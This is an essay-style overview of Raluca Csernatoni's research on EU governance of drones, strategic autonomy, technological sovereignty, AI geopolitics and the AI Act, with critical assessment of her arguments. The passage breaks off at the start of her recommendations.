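# Raluca Csernatoni on EU AI governance, defence and technological sovereignty

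## Her career, her method and her early work on drones, up to 2020

Raluca Csernatoni is a political scientist in Brussels who studies how the European Union funds, regulates and talks about new technologies with military uses, including drones and artificial intelligence (AI). She holds a master's degree and a doctorate in international relations from Central European University. Her *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists research posts at the Université libre de Bruxelles, Belgium's Royal Higher Institute for Defence and Charles University in Prague. In Prague she studied how drones and similar technologies were affecting the EU's defence arrangements, according to the European Leadership Network's profile *Raluca Csernatoni*. She is now a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and a fellow at Carnegie Europe, the Brussels centre of an American think tank, the Carnegie Endowment for International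 Peace.

At Carnegie she also leads the work on new technologies in EU Cyber Direct, a project on cyber diplomacy. The EU funds the project, which has funded some of her later papers, so EU money supports part of her research on EU policy. Her Carnegie Europe profile page, *Raluca Csernatoni*, mentions long reports, op-eds and commentaries alongside her academic work. The shorter pieces include commentaries for Carnegie Europe's blog, Strategic Europe, and answers for "Judy Asks", a series that put one question to several experts. These forms differ a good deal as evidence, because a journal article has to cite its documents and pass peer review, while a commentary gives her judgement in a page or two.

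### Who decides on European defence

Defence in the EU belongs mainly to the member states. Each government commands its own forces, buys its own weapons and can veto most joint EU decisions on defence. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and manages the common budget, has no army, and the EU treaties keep the cost of military operations out of that budget. But the Commission can fund research and industry and propose rules for the single market.

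It has used both to move into defence. In *Emerging Security Technologies and EU Governance* (2020), edited by Calcara, Csernatoni and Lavallée, Antonio Calcara describes the funding. Two trial programmes ran between 2017 and 2020, with €90 million for defence research and €500 million for developing equipment. The European Defence Fund was to follow. It pays for joint defence research out of the EU budget and shares with member states the cost of developing new military technology. Regulation has developed more slowly than funding. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, points out that comprehensive EU rules cover civilian drones but not military ones.

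Four terms recur in Csernatoni's work. A *dual-use technology* has both civilian and military uses, such as a drone that can search for a capsized boat or a tank. *Emerging and disruptive technologies* is the EU and NATO term for technologies such as AI, quantum computing and autonomous systems that may change how wars are fought. *Strategic autonomy* is the EU's aim of being able to act in security and defence without depending on others, chiefly the United States. *Technological sovereignty* is the EU's related aim of controlling, or at least being able to choose, the technologies it relies on.

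She doubts that the last two are accurate descriptions. In a November 2025 interview with E-International Relations, she calls strategic autonomy a "mobilising myth" that justifies investment and cooperation without settling what anyone should build. She had made that argument at length in a 2022 article, but her habit of asking how policy terms influence what people do goes back to her work on drones.

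### How she works

EU Cyber Direct's *Raluca Csernatoni* places her research where international relations, critical security studies, and science and technology studies meet. Her questions come from the last two fields. Scholars in critical security studies examine how an issue comes to be treated as a threat. Irregular migration, for instance, can be treated as a labour, humanitarian or police matter, and a great deal of money depends on the choice. Scholars in science and technology studies examine how technology and society shape each other, including whose purposes went into a design and what people do differently once they own the device.

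Her early articles follow roughly the same steps. She gathers official texts about a technology, such as strategies, funding calls and project descriptions, and picks out the recurring words and the problem that officials expect the technology to solve. Then she asks whom that wording presents as a threat and which other responses it leaves out. Next, she examines the interests involved by asking who lobbied, who sat on the expert group and who won the grant. Last, she asks who first designed the device and how much of its original purpose survives in its new setting.

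Csernatoni tries to explain why a government would choose to buy a surveillance drone rather than a rescue ship, and how a research budget meant for civilian purposes came to pay companies that make weapons. An ordinary capability study doesn't answer these questions. It counts drones, flight hours and costs, and measures the gap with the United States or China, which helps a government decide how to fill that gap. The limitation of her approach is that official texts show how people justify a policy, which can differ from what the policy does.

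### Drones at the border

She had already written about dual-use drones in *Defending Europe* (2016), a paper for the Royal Higher Institute for Defence. *Constructing the EU's high-tech borders*, published in the journal *European Security* in July 2018, is the fullest example of her method. It is about Frontex, the EU's border agency. A 2016 reform had given Frontex more staff, a budget roughly three times that of 2014 and the power to acquire its own equipment, including drones.

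She draws on Frontex and Commission documents, reports by watchdog groups, and descriptions of about twenty research projects that the EU had funded since the mid-2000s. She reports no interviews. (She calls the research programmes "structural funds", but that is the name of the EU's regional aid.) One of the projects, TALOS, developed an autonomous patrol for land borders, with €13 million of EU money and Israel Aerospace Industries among the partners. PERSEUS received over €27 million for maritime surveillance. AEROCEPTOR was meant to let police use drones to stop "non-cooperative" vehicles and boats. ROBORDER planned swarms of robots in the air, on land and at sea.

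Csernatoni finds that these descriptions share the terms "illegal", "cost-efficiency", "automation", "situational awareness" and "unmanned". The TALOS applicants justified the project by describing the EU's eastern frontier as a buffer between Western prosperity and post-Soviet poverty, and listed trafficking, smuggling and illegal migration as the dangers there. A description of another project, SOBCAH, listed "illegal migrants" with drug smugglers and terrorists. This is her strongest single piece of evidence that the funding texts treated migrants as a threat, but she takes the wording from a 2006 article by the Institute of Race Relations, a campaigning body, rather than from the project's own papers.

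EU rules generally barred defence companies from using these civilian grants for military research. Csernatoni argues that the dual-use label let them get round the rule, because a border drone counted as civilian equipment even when the firm developing it also made combat drones. She cites an estimate by the watchdog Statewatch that at least €315 million of EU research funding had gone to drone projects by 2014, almost €120 million of it to major security research projects. Frontex could also use drones without owning any. A member state would ask Frontex for surveillance, Frontex would pass the request to the EU's maritime agency, and that agency would call in a Portuguese or Italian contractor. The images went to Lisbon and from there to Frontex in Warsaw. Responsibility therefore passed through four parties, which a table of drone capabilities would not show.

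The article then draws on Herbert Marcuse, of the Frankfurt School of social theory, who held that a technology, once society accepts it, comes to define what counts as efficient and normal. Csernatoni applies this to drones: if they are cheap and they work, anyone who objects looks irrational, and the question of how to spot migrants displaces the question of why they migrate. Andrew Feenberg, a later critic of technology, adds that designers build values into devices. Drones originated in war, so in her reading using them brings in a military view of the people below as targets to track. She calls this process "dronisation", meaning that high-end technical solutions such as drones take priority within an approach that already treats migration as a security problem.

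Her documents support the claims about vocabulary and money fairly well, but the claim about how border guards come to see migrants is weaker. It rests on theory and on studies of armed drones that, as she says, deal mostly with American warfare. Interviews with drone operators could count against it, as could mission records showing that sightings usually led to rescues. Her conclusion partly concedes this by accepting that drones could help find people in danger and save lives, and one project in her sample, ICARUS, was for search and rescue. She also borrows from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze the idea that machines express a social order but do not by themselves produce it. If he is right, drones are more a result of the policy than a cause of it, and removing them would leave it much as it was.

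Koslowski and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones along Borders*, compare the United States with the EU and describe a case that is harder for her argument to explain. Humanitarian organisations also fly drones over the Mediterranean, looking for the same boats as the military aircraft. So a drone's military origin does not determine its use, and who operates it and under what orders may matter more. Koslowski and Schulzke find that border drones have contradictory effects, and that it is hard to say whether drone security is desirable at all.

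Later spending went the way she expected. Statewatch's *New analysis* of Frontex drones, from 2020, describes the EU as expanding air surveillance over the Mediterranean instead of providing ships for rescue. In an August 2024 Euractiv article excerpted in Statewatch's *Media coverage*, Statewatch researcher Yasha Maccanico said Frontex had spent about €275 million on technology pilots from 2014 to 2022, many of them related to drones. This is decent support for the claim about priorities, though not very independent, since Statewatch was also one of her main sources in 2018. It doesn't address the claim about perception.

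### From the border to the defence industry

In *Between rhetoric and practice*, published in *Critical Military Studies* in March 2019, Csernatoni extends the argument from border control to defence. She asks why EU institutions promoted drones so fast when the technology was complex, increasingly automated and contested. She argues that officials and experts presented drones as both highly capable and cheap, a "double-efficiency" framing that made them the obvious choice for internal and external security. The documents she cites include strategies of the European Defence Agency, through which governments cooperate on equipment, Council decisions, and the Commission's 2016 plan for a defence fund. She sees in them a trend towards militarisation through civilian innovation, with the EU drawing on a competitive commercial sector to build military capacity.

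One objection is that drones may simply be capable and cheap, in which case the framing is accurate and needs no special theory to explain it. Deciding between the two readings would take cost comparisons with crewed aircraft and satellites, and cases in which officials kept making the efficiency argument after the figures no longer supported it. Cases in which governments heard the same argument and still declined to cooperate would also weaken her account, because they would suggest that the language has less influence than she thinks.

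### The 2020 book

By 2020 she had moved from studying drones to studying how the EU governs emerging security technologies in general. She edited *Emerging Security Technologies and EU Governance* (Routledge) with Antonio Calcara, who works on arms procurement, and Chantal Lavallée, who studies the Commission's role in security. The editors criticize scholars of international relations for treating technology as something that has effects but needs no explaining, and scholars of science and technology for seldom looking at security or the EU.

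The chapters follow the scheme in their subtitle, *Actors, Practices and Processes*. Each of the thirteen covers one field, such as cyber defence, border technology or brain research. Its author describes what the EU has done there, identifies the actors, examines their tools and their dealings with one another, and assesses how the governance works in practice. By governance the editors mean the coordinated management of an issue by several separate authorities, public and private, through formal rules and informal arrangements. They define it this broadly because commercial firms now do most of the inventing, which a study of defence ministries alone would miss. They report that American defence research fell from 36 per cent of the world's research and development in 1960 to 3 per cent in 2016.

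Csernatoni and Lavallée wrote the last of the thirteen chapters, which compares EU policy on civilian drones with EU policy on AI. They argue that the Commission gained authority in both fields by collecting expertise, and they call the result "smart governance", a term from the sociologist Helmut Willke. The EU originally had authority only over civilian aircraft heavier than 150 kilograms, and member states regulated the rest. The Commission held a hearing on drones in 2009 and a series of five workshops from 2011, and it funded research throughout. The knowledge it gathered from industry and regulators helped to justify its claim to lead. It then pointed to the patchwork of national rules as an obstacle to a European market. Common EU rules for operators and manufacturers came into force in 2019.

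AI policy followed a similar route at an earlier stage. An expert group from industry, universities and civil society produced ethics guidelines in April 2019 and 33 policy recommendations that June, and the EU set aside €1.5 billion for AI research between 2018 and 2020. According to the chapter, the guidelines were not binding. The chapter leaves open whether the emphasis on ethics would hold back European firms or give them an advantage with customers who wanted trustworthy products.

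The tone has changed markedly since the 2018 border article, in which EU research money for dual-use drones looks like a back door to militarised policing. In the chapter, similar money helps the Commission build up a European sector, and the Commission appears as a capable and fairly principled manager. Both views can be true, since the first concerns surveillance of migrants and the second mostly concerns aviation safety and consumer trust. But the chapter relies on desk research into speeches, press releases and policy papers, much of it the Commission's own account of itself. Only a comparison of what outside experts submitted with what the Commission adopted could show whether they changed the rules or just lent their names to them.

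Other parts of the same book give grounds for doubt. In the introduction, Calcara and colleagues observe that the EU's expert groups on these technologies meet behind closed doors and by invitation. Ciara Bracken-Roche, the criminologist who wrote the conclusion, had studied drone policy in Canada through interviews and freedom-of-information requests. She found that government, industry and the military dealt mainly with one another, while privacy experts and civil liberties groups stayed outside these discussions, and that officials then misjudged what the public thought. If the EU works in the same way, "smart" governance may only mean that well-connected groups make the decisions.

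EU drone policy has since moved towards military uses, which the 2020 chapter largely set aside. The Commission's Drone Strategy 2.0, of November 2022, aimed to build a market for drone services and strengthen links between the civilian and defence industries. Lavallée and Martins (2023), in *Reframing Civil–Military Relations in the EU*, read it as part of a wider turn to dual-use technology. After a run of drone incidents across Europe in late 2025, the Commission published an action plan on drone and counter-drone security. SwissCore's *What the Drone Action Plan signals for EU R&I* concludes that Brussels no longer treats drones solely as a matter of aviation or industrial policy. Csernatoni had described this shift years earlier. Her explanation emphasised industry lobbying and the language of efficiency, but the war in Ukraine and unidentified aircraft over European territory would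 probably have pushed the Commission the same way without either.

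## From strategic autonomy to technological sovereignty and the AI race, 2021 to 2025

In 2021 Csernatoni moved beyond drones to the broader question of how much technology the EU would have to develop itself to act independently. She explains in *The EU's Rise as a Defense Technological Power* (2021) that the phrase "strategic autonomy" comes from French strategic thinking, and that from the 1990s it usually meant that the EU should be able to run a modest military operation in its own neighbourhood without the United States or NATO. Ursula von der Leyen, who became president of the Commission in 2019, promised a "geopolitical" Commission. Under her, officials extended strategic autonomy to data, energy, space and computer chips, and began to speak of "technological", "digital" and "data" sovereignty.

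Csernatoni uses "digital sovereignty" to mean technological sovereignty applied to cyberspace. Thierry Breton, then internal market commissioner, said it depended on computing power, control over data and secure connections.

### What the EU lacked in 2021

The 2021 article reads more like advice to the EU than like her 2018 study of border drones. She sorts the EU's efforts into four areas: military research, civilian research and digitalisation, the security of infrastructure and supplies, and regulation. She considers regulation the EU's main strength but finds the EU short of money, suppliers and coordination.

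The European Defence Fund shows how short money was. It was first proposed at €13 billion for 2021 to 2027 but ended up with about €8 billion. Csernatoni suggests that some governments wanted a smaller EU budget overall, while others expected to pay more into the fund than they would get back. The Commission set aside up to 8 per cent of the fund, or about €640 million over seven years, for disruptive technologies. Europe also depended on other countries for advanced chips, and she expected that developing its own would take years. EU funding was split among many separate programmes, and the civil, defence and space industries did research in different ways.

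Csernatoni recommends large, sustained investment in new technologies, closer links between the programmes, and more willingness among governments to cooperate. She also wants the EU to work with partners on international rules that protect human rights, and to produce advanced technology as well as regulation. Her recommendations are sensible but general. She names no sum or deadline, and she doesn't say which technologies the EU should give up on if it can't afford them all.

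### How a defence vocabulary spread

In the 2021 article, Csernatoni mostly accepts technological sovereignty as a goal, though she calls the talk about it "conceptually ambiguous". That ambiguity is the subject of *The EU’s hegemonic imaginaries* (Csernatoni, 2022), published in *European Security*. In it, she asks whether EU institutions have carried the logic of "high politics", which covers matters of survival such as war and defence, into "lower", more technical policy fields such as research grants and rules for data.

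She calls "strategic autonomy" and "technological sovereignty" *floating signifiers*, terms with no fixed meaning that different groups can adopt for different purposes. Her later paper *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives two examples. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted Europe to rely less on the United States and to keep out of US tensions with China. Five smaller member states, including the Netherlands and Finland, signed a paper in July 2023 on "open" strategic autonomy, meaning coping alone if necessary and cooperating whenever possible. Both camps could support a programme in the name of autonomy while disagreeing about how closely Europe should align with the United States.

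An idea is *hegemonic* when so many people take it for granted that even its opponents have to argue in its terms. A *sociotechnical imaginary* is a shared picture of a desirable future built on technology, which guides funding and law in the present. Csernatoni's title combines the two terms because she thinks the picture of a strategically independent and technologically sovereign EU is becoming hegemonic.

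In Csernatoni's account, "autonomy" already sounds urgent because in defence it concerns survival, and officials then apply it to chips, cloud computing or data. Buying from a foreign supplier, once mainly a question of price and quality, now looks like a weakness that an enemy could exploit. This makes common EU action seem justified, and much of that action falls in fields where the Commission has real powers, such as research and the single market. The measures she had listed in 2021 include screening of foreign investment, advice to governments on risky 5G suppliers and tighter export controls on surveillance technology.

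In 2021, for example, Csernatoni discussed an action plan on "synergies" between the civil, defence and space industries, which the Commission had published that February. She counts eight uses of "technological sovereignty" and thirty-one of "synergies" in its seventeen pages. The plan describes critical technologies as those that matter to all three industries and that Europe needs in order to avoid depending too much on outsiders. Once a chip or a piece of software fits that description, it makes sense to plan civilian and military research together and share results between them. The plan also gave the Commission a new observatory to monitor critical technologies and Europe's dependence on others for them. Two months later, the draft AI Act, which covers civilian products and excludes military AI, used the same vocabulary, stating that only common action by the EU could "protect the Union's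 digital sovereignty".

The word count is evidence that the vocabulary had spread, but not that it changed anyone's decision. Testing that would require comparing similar proposals with and without the language of sovereignty to see which ones governments funded. The Defence Fund counts somewhat against her, because it was the programme closest to the original meaning of strategic autonomy and still ended up with about €5 billion less than first proposed.

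By 2025 Csernatoni had become more impatient with talk of autonomy. In an interview with E-International Relations, she called it a "mobilising myth". She granted that it makes clear the goal of depending less on the United States, but said it confuses the means, because states and institutions interpret it differently and set up overlapping funds. "Myths expire if not anchored to verifiable milestones", she warned. Asked how to judge Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of "tech sovereignty", she mentioned more pooled funding, shared rules for supply chains and a single European position on AI governance. None of these would directly measure Europe's dependence. A better milestone might be the share of European public data held by foreign cloud companies, or how long a factory could run if an overseas chip supplier stopped deliveries.

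The Martens Centre, the think tank of von der Leyen's centre-right party family, argues in *European sovereignty between autonomy and dependence* (2023) that sovereignty is a necessary guide for policy, provided that nobody takes it to mean self-sufficiency in everything or an equal distance from Washington and Beijing. That condition would make the term more precise but less widely supported, if Csernatoni is right that governments back it because each can read its own policy into it.

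### Is the idea new?

Other scholars agree with her that the language of sovereignty affects policy, but they disagree about where it came from. Jocelyn Mawdsley and Bruno Oliveira Martins summarise their research on the European Defence Fund in *How the Past and the Future shaped the European Defence Fund*, on the blog of the *Journal of Common Market Studies*. They trace the fund to beliefs formed in the late 1960s that Europe was falling dangerously behind American technology and that military research drives civilian innovation and economic growth. Networks around the Commission kept these beliefs alive through successive research programmes until the fund put them into practice. Mawdsley and Martins consider the beliefs outdated in many ways.

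Like Csernatoni, they treat the fund as the product of a shared picture of the future, though Martins has written with her on disruptive technologies, so the agreement is not fully independent. They differ from her in seeing industrial and military aims as mixed from the start, whereas she describes a security logic moving out of defence and into technology policy. Both could be right if the fear of dependence is old and only its extension to data and AI, under the name of sovereignty, is new. *French Sociotechnical Imaginaries of Strategic Autonomy* (2022), a conference paper, explains the recent broadening more simply. It links strategic autonomy to France, where defence companies have had an unusually large place in economic planning, and to the speeches of Breton, who is French. On that view, much of what Csernatoni attributes to the EU institutions came from one member state's tradition.

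*Digital/sovereignty and European security integration* (Bellanova, Carrapico and Duez, 2022), published in the same issue of *European Security* as her article, distinguishes sovereignty *over* the digital, such as control of networks, from sovereignty *through* the digital, such as police and border databases. European authorities had been building such databases for decades, starting long before anyone in Brussels spoke of digital sovereignty. This suggests that much of the policy would have come about without the term, which is a problem for any account that relies heavily on vocabulary. *Digital sovereignty, geopolitical imaginaries, and the reproduction of European identity*, a study of particular technology projects, is more helpful to her. It finds that Europe's weak digital industries do count as a security issue in these projects, with China and to a lesser degree the United States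 as threats as well as competitors.

Csernatoni expected the various sovereignty agendas to produce a more unified picture of the EU, but the war in Ukraine seems to have split it. *War economy vs European Silicon Valley?* describes two visions that have competed since 2022, one of mass industrial rearmament and the other of new, disruptive technologies with civilian and military uses. The two visions call for different spending, even when supporters of both speak of autonomy.

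### The AI race

She had already tried her method on AI in a conference paper, *Artificial (In)Security and the EU*, which lists "arms race" and "technological supremacy" among the stock phrases of European security policy. The 2024 paper applies it at length. She calls the subject *technopolitics*, meaning how AI and political power, interests and narratives shape each other.

Csernatoni describes two kinds of narrative. Narratives of power present AI as something that will decide which states rise and fall, making a race for it unavoidable. Narratives of disruption present it as a radical break that will transform society, for better or worse, whatever anyone does. Both make the future look inevitable, and she asks whom they serve. Her fuller answer, in the 2025 interview, is that talk of a decisive technology justifies subsidies, faster military purchasing and huge data centres. It also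 attracts speculative money and raises the value of AI companies, and people then cite the spending as proof that AI is changing the world. This is a plausible explanation of share prices and budgets, but it is less useful for judging what the systems can do, which people can test directly.

Her best argument is that governments and companies may cut corners on safety and refuse rules that could slow them down if they merely believe they are in an arms race, almost regardless of who is ahead. She had made the point about five weeks earlier in a commentary, *How the EU Can Navigate the Geopolitics of AI* (2024), where she warned that fear of falling behind could irreversibly damage responsible practice.

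Yet she also measures the EU by the standards of the AI race. She cites Stanford University figures that put private investment in AI in 2022 at $47.4 billion in the United States and $13.4 billion in China. She compares these with €1.5 billion from the EU's research programme for 2018 to 2020 and €2.5 billion from its Digital Europe Programme for 2021 to 2027. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the European sums leave out investment by companies and national governments. She also gives a broader estimate from AI Watch, the Commission's monitoring service, which found that the EU invested between €13 billion and €16 billion in 2020, with a target of €20 billion a year by 2030, and that the United States spent nearly twice as much.

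She concludes from these figures that there is "little evidence" that the EU can achieve technological sovereignty or lead the world in AI, and that it must back its rhetoric with significant funding. This advice is hard to reconcile with her criticism of the AI race, because a European government that followed it would compete harder in a race she wants everyone to slow down. She could reply that Europe needs only enough capacity to avoid dependence, but she doesn't say how much that is.

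Csernatoni also doubts the *Brussels effect*, in which firms and governments outside the EU adopt its rules. She expects parts of the AI Act to influence global markets but concludes that the Act alone will not set a comprehensive world standard. By early 2024 the G7, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the United Nations, the United States and China all had or were developing their own AI principles, rules or advisory bodies. The EU had no common foreign policy on AI, and France worried that the Act would hold back French AI companies. Csernatoni thinks a global approach would achieve little without China, but that including China would reopen arguments about democracy and human rights.

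### Extinction and superintelligence

Csernatoni discusses extinction only briefly in the paper. When she writes that it is "now uncontroversial" to think that AI could really cause human extinction, she is giving an example of how far a narrative of disruption has spread, although out of context the remark looks like agreement. She calls the existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as people in every area) "a powerful and radical idea" and refers to "growing fears and superstitions" about a superintelligence that will soon take over. She also cites a Carnegie colleague, Matt O'Shaughnessy, who warned that hype about superintelligence could draw attention and money away from more pressing risks.

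Csernatoni writes that the first step is to collect "more concrete evidence" on whether AI poses an existential risk, but she thinks it equally important to ask where the idea came from and whom it serves. She doesn't rule out extinction or estimate its probability. Her European example is von der Leyen, who in September 2023 quoted a statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Csernatoni concludes that the EU has fallen into "narrative traps" that, "whether true or false", make some futures look inevitable and leave decision-makers with fewer options.

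A narrative about AI risk can serve someone's interests and still be true. The size of the risk depends on what AI systems can do, whether they come to pursue aims their developers did not intend, and whether people can still correct or stop them. Csernatoni asks for evidence on the risk but examines none of these questions. She also calls it imperative to debunk such narratives "whether they are true or false". Nobody can debunk a true claim, so she presumably means that one should look at a claim's influence as well as its accuracy.

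Csernatoni reports that technology companies prefer voluntary commitments and resist hard regulation, which also gives them a reason to play down catastrophic risks. If a company's interests can explain both the warning and the denial, we can't use them to judge which is correct. Her question is still worth asking if the danger is real, because companies could use a real danger to obtain rules that suit them and shut out smaller competitors.

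At the end of the paper, her view is closer to that of the people who issue the warnings than her tone suggests. She describes AI as a technology "still not fully understood or controlled", says that competition could create insurmountable risks, and thinks a détente may be crucial to humanity's long-term safety. She attributes the danger to rivalry between states and companies, while others worry more about machines with aims of their own, but people in either camp could support the same slowdown.

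### From sovereignty to "AI Empire"

Csernatoni returned to the subject in 2025 with a harder line. *Myth, Power, and Agency* (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025) collects separately signed essays that grew out of an EU Cyber Direct-funded seminar in The Hague. In the essay on apocalyptic stories about AI, the political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that people who claim to know how the world might end gain authority over what everyone else should do about it. In her own essay, on technology companies and sovereignty, Csernatoni says that claims about the imminent arrival of general AI or superintelligence "remain speculative in nature" and "lack robust scientific support".

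In 2024 she had asked for evidence, but here she gives a verdict without citing any tests or forecasts. Her verdict is also about timing, and a danger can be serious without being imminent. AI systems have become far more capable since she wrote. She places "the real risk" in the power of a few companies over knowledge and social life. That risk may well be real too, but it doesn't reduce the other one.

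The essay borrows the idea of "Empire" from the philosophers Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri, who argued in 2000 that power was passing from nation states to a global network without borders or a centre. Csernatoni thinks that large technology companies now fit this description. Traditional arms manufacturers mostly served their governments' aims, whereas companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon own the infrastructure, data and computing power on which governments depend, and some have become actors in the war in Ukraine. The argument's weak point is that most of these companies are American and closely tied to the American state, so this empire may have a centre after all. Csernatoni raises this difficulty but leaves it open. It matters for the EU because European suppliers would reduce its dependence if the companies are an extension of American power, but if the problem is corporate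 power itself, a European technology giant could reproduce it.

*‘Rescuing Europe’ and ‘balancing powers’*, published in *Environment and Planning D*, is a postcolonial critique of European digital sovereignty. It connects today's language of sovereignty to colonial-era ideas of saving Europe and balancing the great powers, and to infrastructure that extracted wealth from colonies before the EU existed. It argues that this pattern is returning in the Global South through the Global Gateway, the EU's programme for financing infrastructure abroad. In her 2022 article, Csernatoni is also suspicious of sovereignty talk, but she focuses on how it affects European integration. By the 2025 interview she had moved closer to the postcolonial view. She mentioned biometric surveillance in Kenya and outsourced content moderation in the Philippines, and said that the AI race reproduces colonial hierarchies.

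Her criticism there is mostly of the technology industry and the race between great powers, whereas the postcolonial critique concerns the EU's own projects. That charge is more uncomfortable for the EU, and similar language is not enough to prove it. Better evidence would be the terms of the contracts: who owns the cables and data centres, who earns the revenue, and whether the governments concerned could have refused.

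## The EU AI Act, deregulation and AI agents, 2024 to 2026

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, giving Csernatoni a finished law to assess. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out the Act's four levels of risk. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, if they meet requirements on matters including data, record-keeping and human oversight. Chatbots and image generators mainly have to make clear that people are dealing with AI. Most other systems have almost no obligations. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large models that companies use to build other products.

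### The national security exemption

Article 2 exempts military and national security uses from the Act. Csernatoni (2025) argues in *The EU’s AI Power Play* that this exemption is "effectively permitting EU governments to deploy AI systems for mass surveillance", for example at protests or borders. She adds that it extends to private companies and possibly to foreign states that supply the technology, and she holds a group of governments led by France responsible for the exemption.

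Her claim closely matches *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), an investigation published four months earlier that analysed more than 100 documents from closed meetings of EU ambassadors. In November 2022 the French representative insisted on keeping the exclusion of security and defence "at all costs", and eight other governments later backed France. The evidence for the lobbying is good, but the legal effect is narrower than Csernatoni suggests.

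The Act does not apply to AI sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. This exemption does not cover ordinary police work. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou explains in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that a system also used for law enforcement must comply with the Act.

Article 5, in the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, bars police from using live facial recognition or similar biometric identification in public spaces, except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or independent authority must approve each use beforehand or, in an emergency, receive the request within 24 hours. Police may only look for a specific person, so they could not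 scan a demonstration just to find out who attended.

Csernatoni still has a point about relabelling. According to a recital that the German data protection consultancy DATUREX reproduces, a system sold for policing falls outside the Act when someone uses it for national security. A government could call a protest a national security threat and then use ordinary police software without the Act's safeguards. The ban also covers only live identification, while the Act treats searches of recorded footage as high-risk.

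Her case is stronger at borders, mostly for a reason she doesn't give. The Act's preamble excludes border control areas from its definition of public spaces, so the ban on live identification does not apply there. Statewatch adds in *EU’s secretive security AI plans need critical democratic scrutiny, says new report* that the Act does not protect people abroad whose visa applications will go through AI systems.

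Vogiatzoglou points out, however, that data protection law and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply to uses exempt from the AI Act. She also thinks the Act's exemption for private companies conflicts with a 2020 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, which limited the national security exception to purely governmental activity. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that he expected the exemptions to have little practical effect. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches at Csernatoni's university, was less hopeful, because most oversight begins only after a violation.

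The Commission wants a narrow reading of the national security exemption, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, but the Commission's guidelines are not binding. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that about a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement. Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* notes that governments often classify their national security uses of AI, so abuses could stay hidden. Csernatoni's word "permitting" is too strong, but she is right that the Act itself offers little protection once a government successfully invokes national security.

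### Generative AI and democracy

In *Can Democracy Survive the Disruptive Power of AI?*, Csernatoni (2024) also argues that generative AI, which produces text, images, audio and video, lets political parties and foreign states spread persuasive falsehoods faster than governments can respond. Her examples include fake audio of a Slovak opposition leader and a fake image of Taylor Swift endorsing Donald Trump. She expects people who can no longer tell what is real to lose trust in elections, and she thinks women in politics face the greatest threat from deepfakes. She wants binding rules for technology companies, marks that identify AI-generated content, and public education like Finland's. She admits that hidden marks are easy to tamper with and that even trained experts struggle to spot fakes. Her examples show that fakes spread, but not that they changed votes. Showing that would require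 comparing voters who saw a fake with similar voters who did not.

In *Assessing Information Ecosystems*, Csernatoni and Wanless (2026) argue that the EU treats sabotage, cyberattacks, disinformation and economic pressure too much as separate problems. They propose regular national assessments of how people, media, platforms and infrastructure depend on one another. They also want democratic control of digital infrastructure as well as European suppliers, which partly answers the worry that a European technology giant could simply replace an American one.

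### The argument against deregulation

By early 2025 the Commission was promising simpler rules and more AI investment. In her 2025 paper, Csernatoni responds to the claim that regulation explains why Europe is behind. She thinks the larger obstacles are a shortage of capital, a market split along national lines, and dependence on foreign cloud companies, which rent out computing power and storage. Loosening the rules would leave all of these in place. It would also remove some protection for citizens and weaken the Brussels effect.

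Many of her figures come from the 2024 report on EU competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. In 2023 the EU attracted $8 billion in venture capital for AI, compared with $68 billion in the United States and $15 billion in China. Of the foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) developed since 2017, 73 per cent came from the United States and 15 per cent from China. Only 11 per cent of EU companies used AI, against a target of 75 per cent by 2030.

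Csernatoni wrote in 2025 that Amazon, Google and Microsoft held nearly 70 per cent of the European cloud market, while the largest European provider had 2 per cent. She also cited a February 2025 report by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, which estimated that complete digital independence would cost €300 billion over ten years. In December 2024 the EU chose seven groups to build "AI factories" for €2.1 billion. These offer computing power and expertise to companies and researchers.

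She then attacks what she calls the Silicon Valley myth, the belief that American technology flourished because the state did not interfere. The US government funded much of the early work behind the internet, satellite navigation and Apple's products, and private investors arrived once the biggest risks had passed. She concludes that long-term public funding matters more than deregulation. The history supports her point about public funding, but it doesn't show that regulation is harmless, because a country could need both generous funding and light regulation.

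Csernatoni also thinks American politicians and companies promote the story of European overregulation for their own benefit. JD Vance, the US vice president, warned against "excessive regulation" of AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, reported that year that large technology companies had shaped the guidelines on how their AI systems should respect fundamental rights. In March it emerged that the United States was willing to use Ukraine's reliance on the Starlink satellite network to put pressure on Kyiv. Csernatoni takes this as a warning to Europe. But US pressure can't explain why Draghi reached a similar view, or why European governments, by her own account, lobbied to loosen the Act.

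### Draghi's case and her recommendations

Draghi argued that inconsistent and restrictive rules make it harder for innovative companies to grow. He counted about 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. Google can hire lawyers to deal with them more easily than a company with ten employees can, so strict rules may protect the large firms that Csernatoni wants to restrain. Besides deregulation, Draghi called for €750 billion to €800 billion of extra investment a year.

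They agree on much of the diagnosis, but Csernatoni separates causes that may be linked. Differing national rules help split the European market. Regulation may also be part of why investors stay away, which would make the shortage of capital one of its effects. Her figures show the size of the gap but not its cause. It would help to compare investment in European companies covered by the high-risk rules with investment in similar companies that aren't.

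Csernatoni concedes part of Draghi's argument. She writes that Europe's reputation for strict rules, deserved or not, deters founders and investors "before ideas even reach the drawing board", and that some start-ups choose safer projects or move abroad. If that is true, regulation does real harm, even though the AI Act leaves most systems unregulated.

Csernatoni makes three recommendations:

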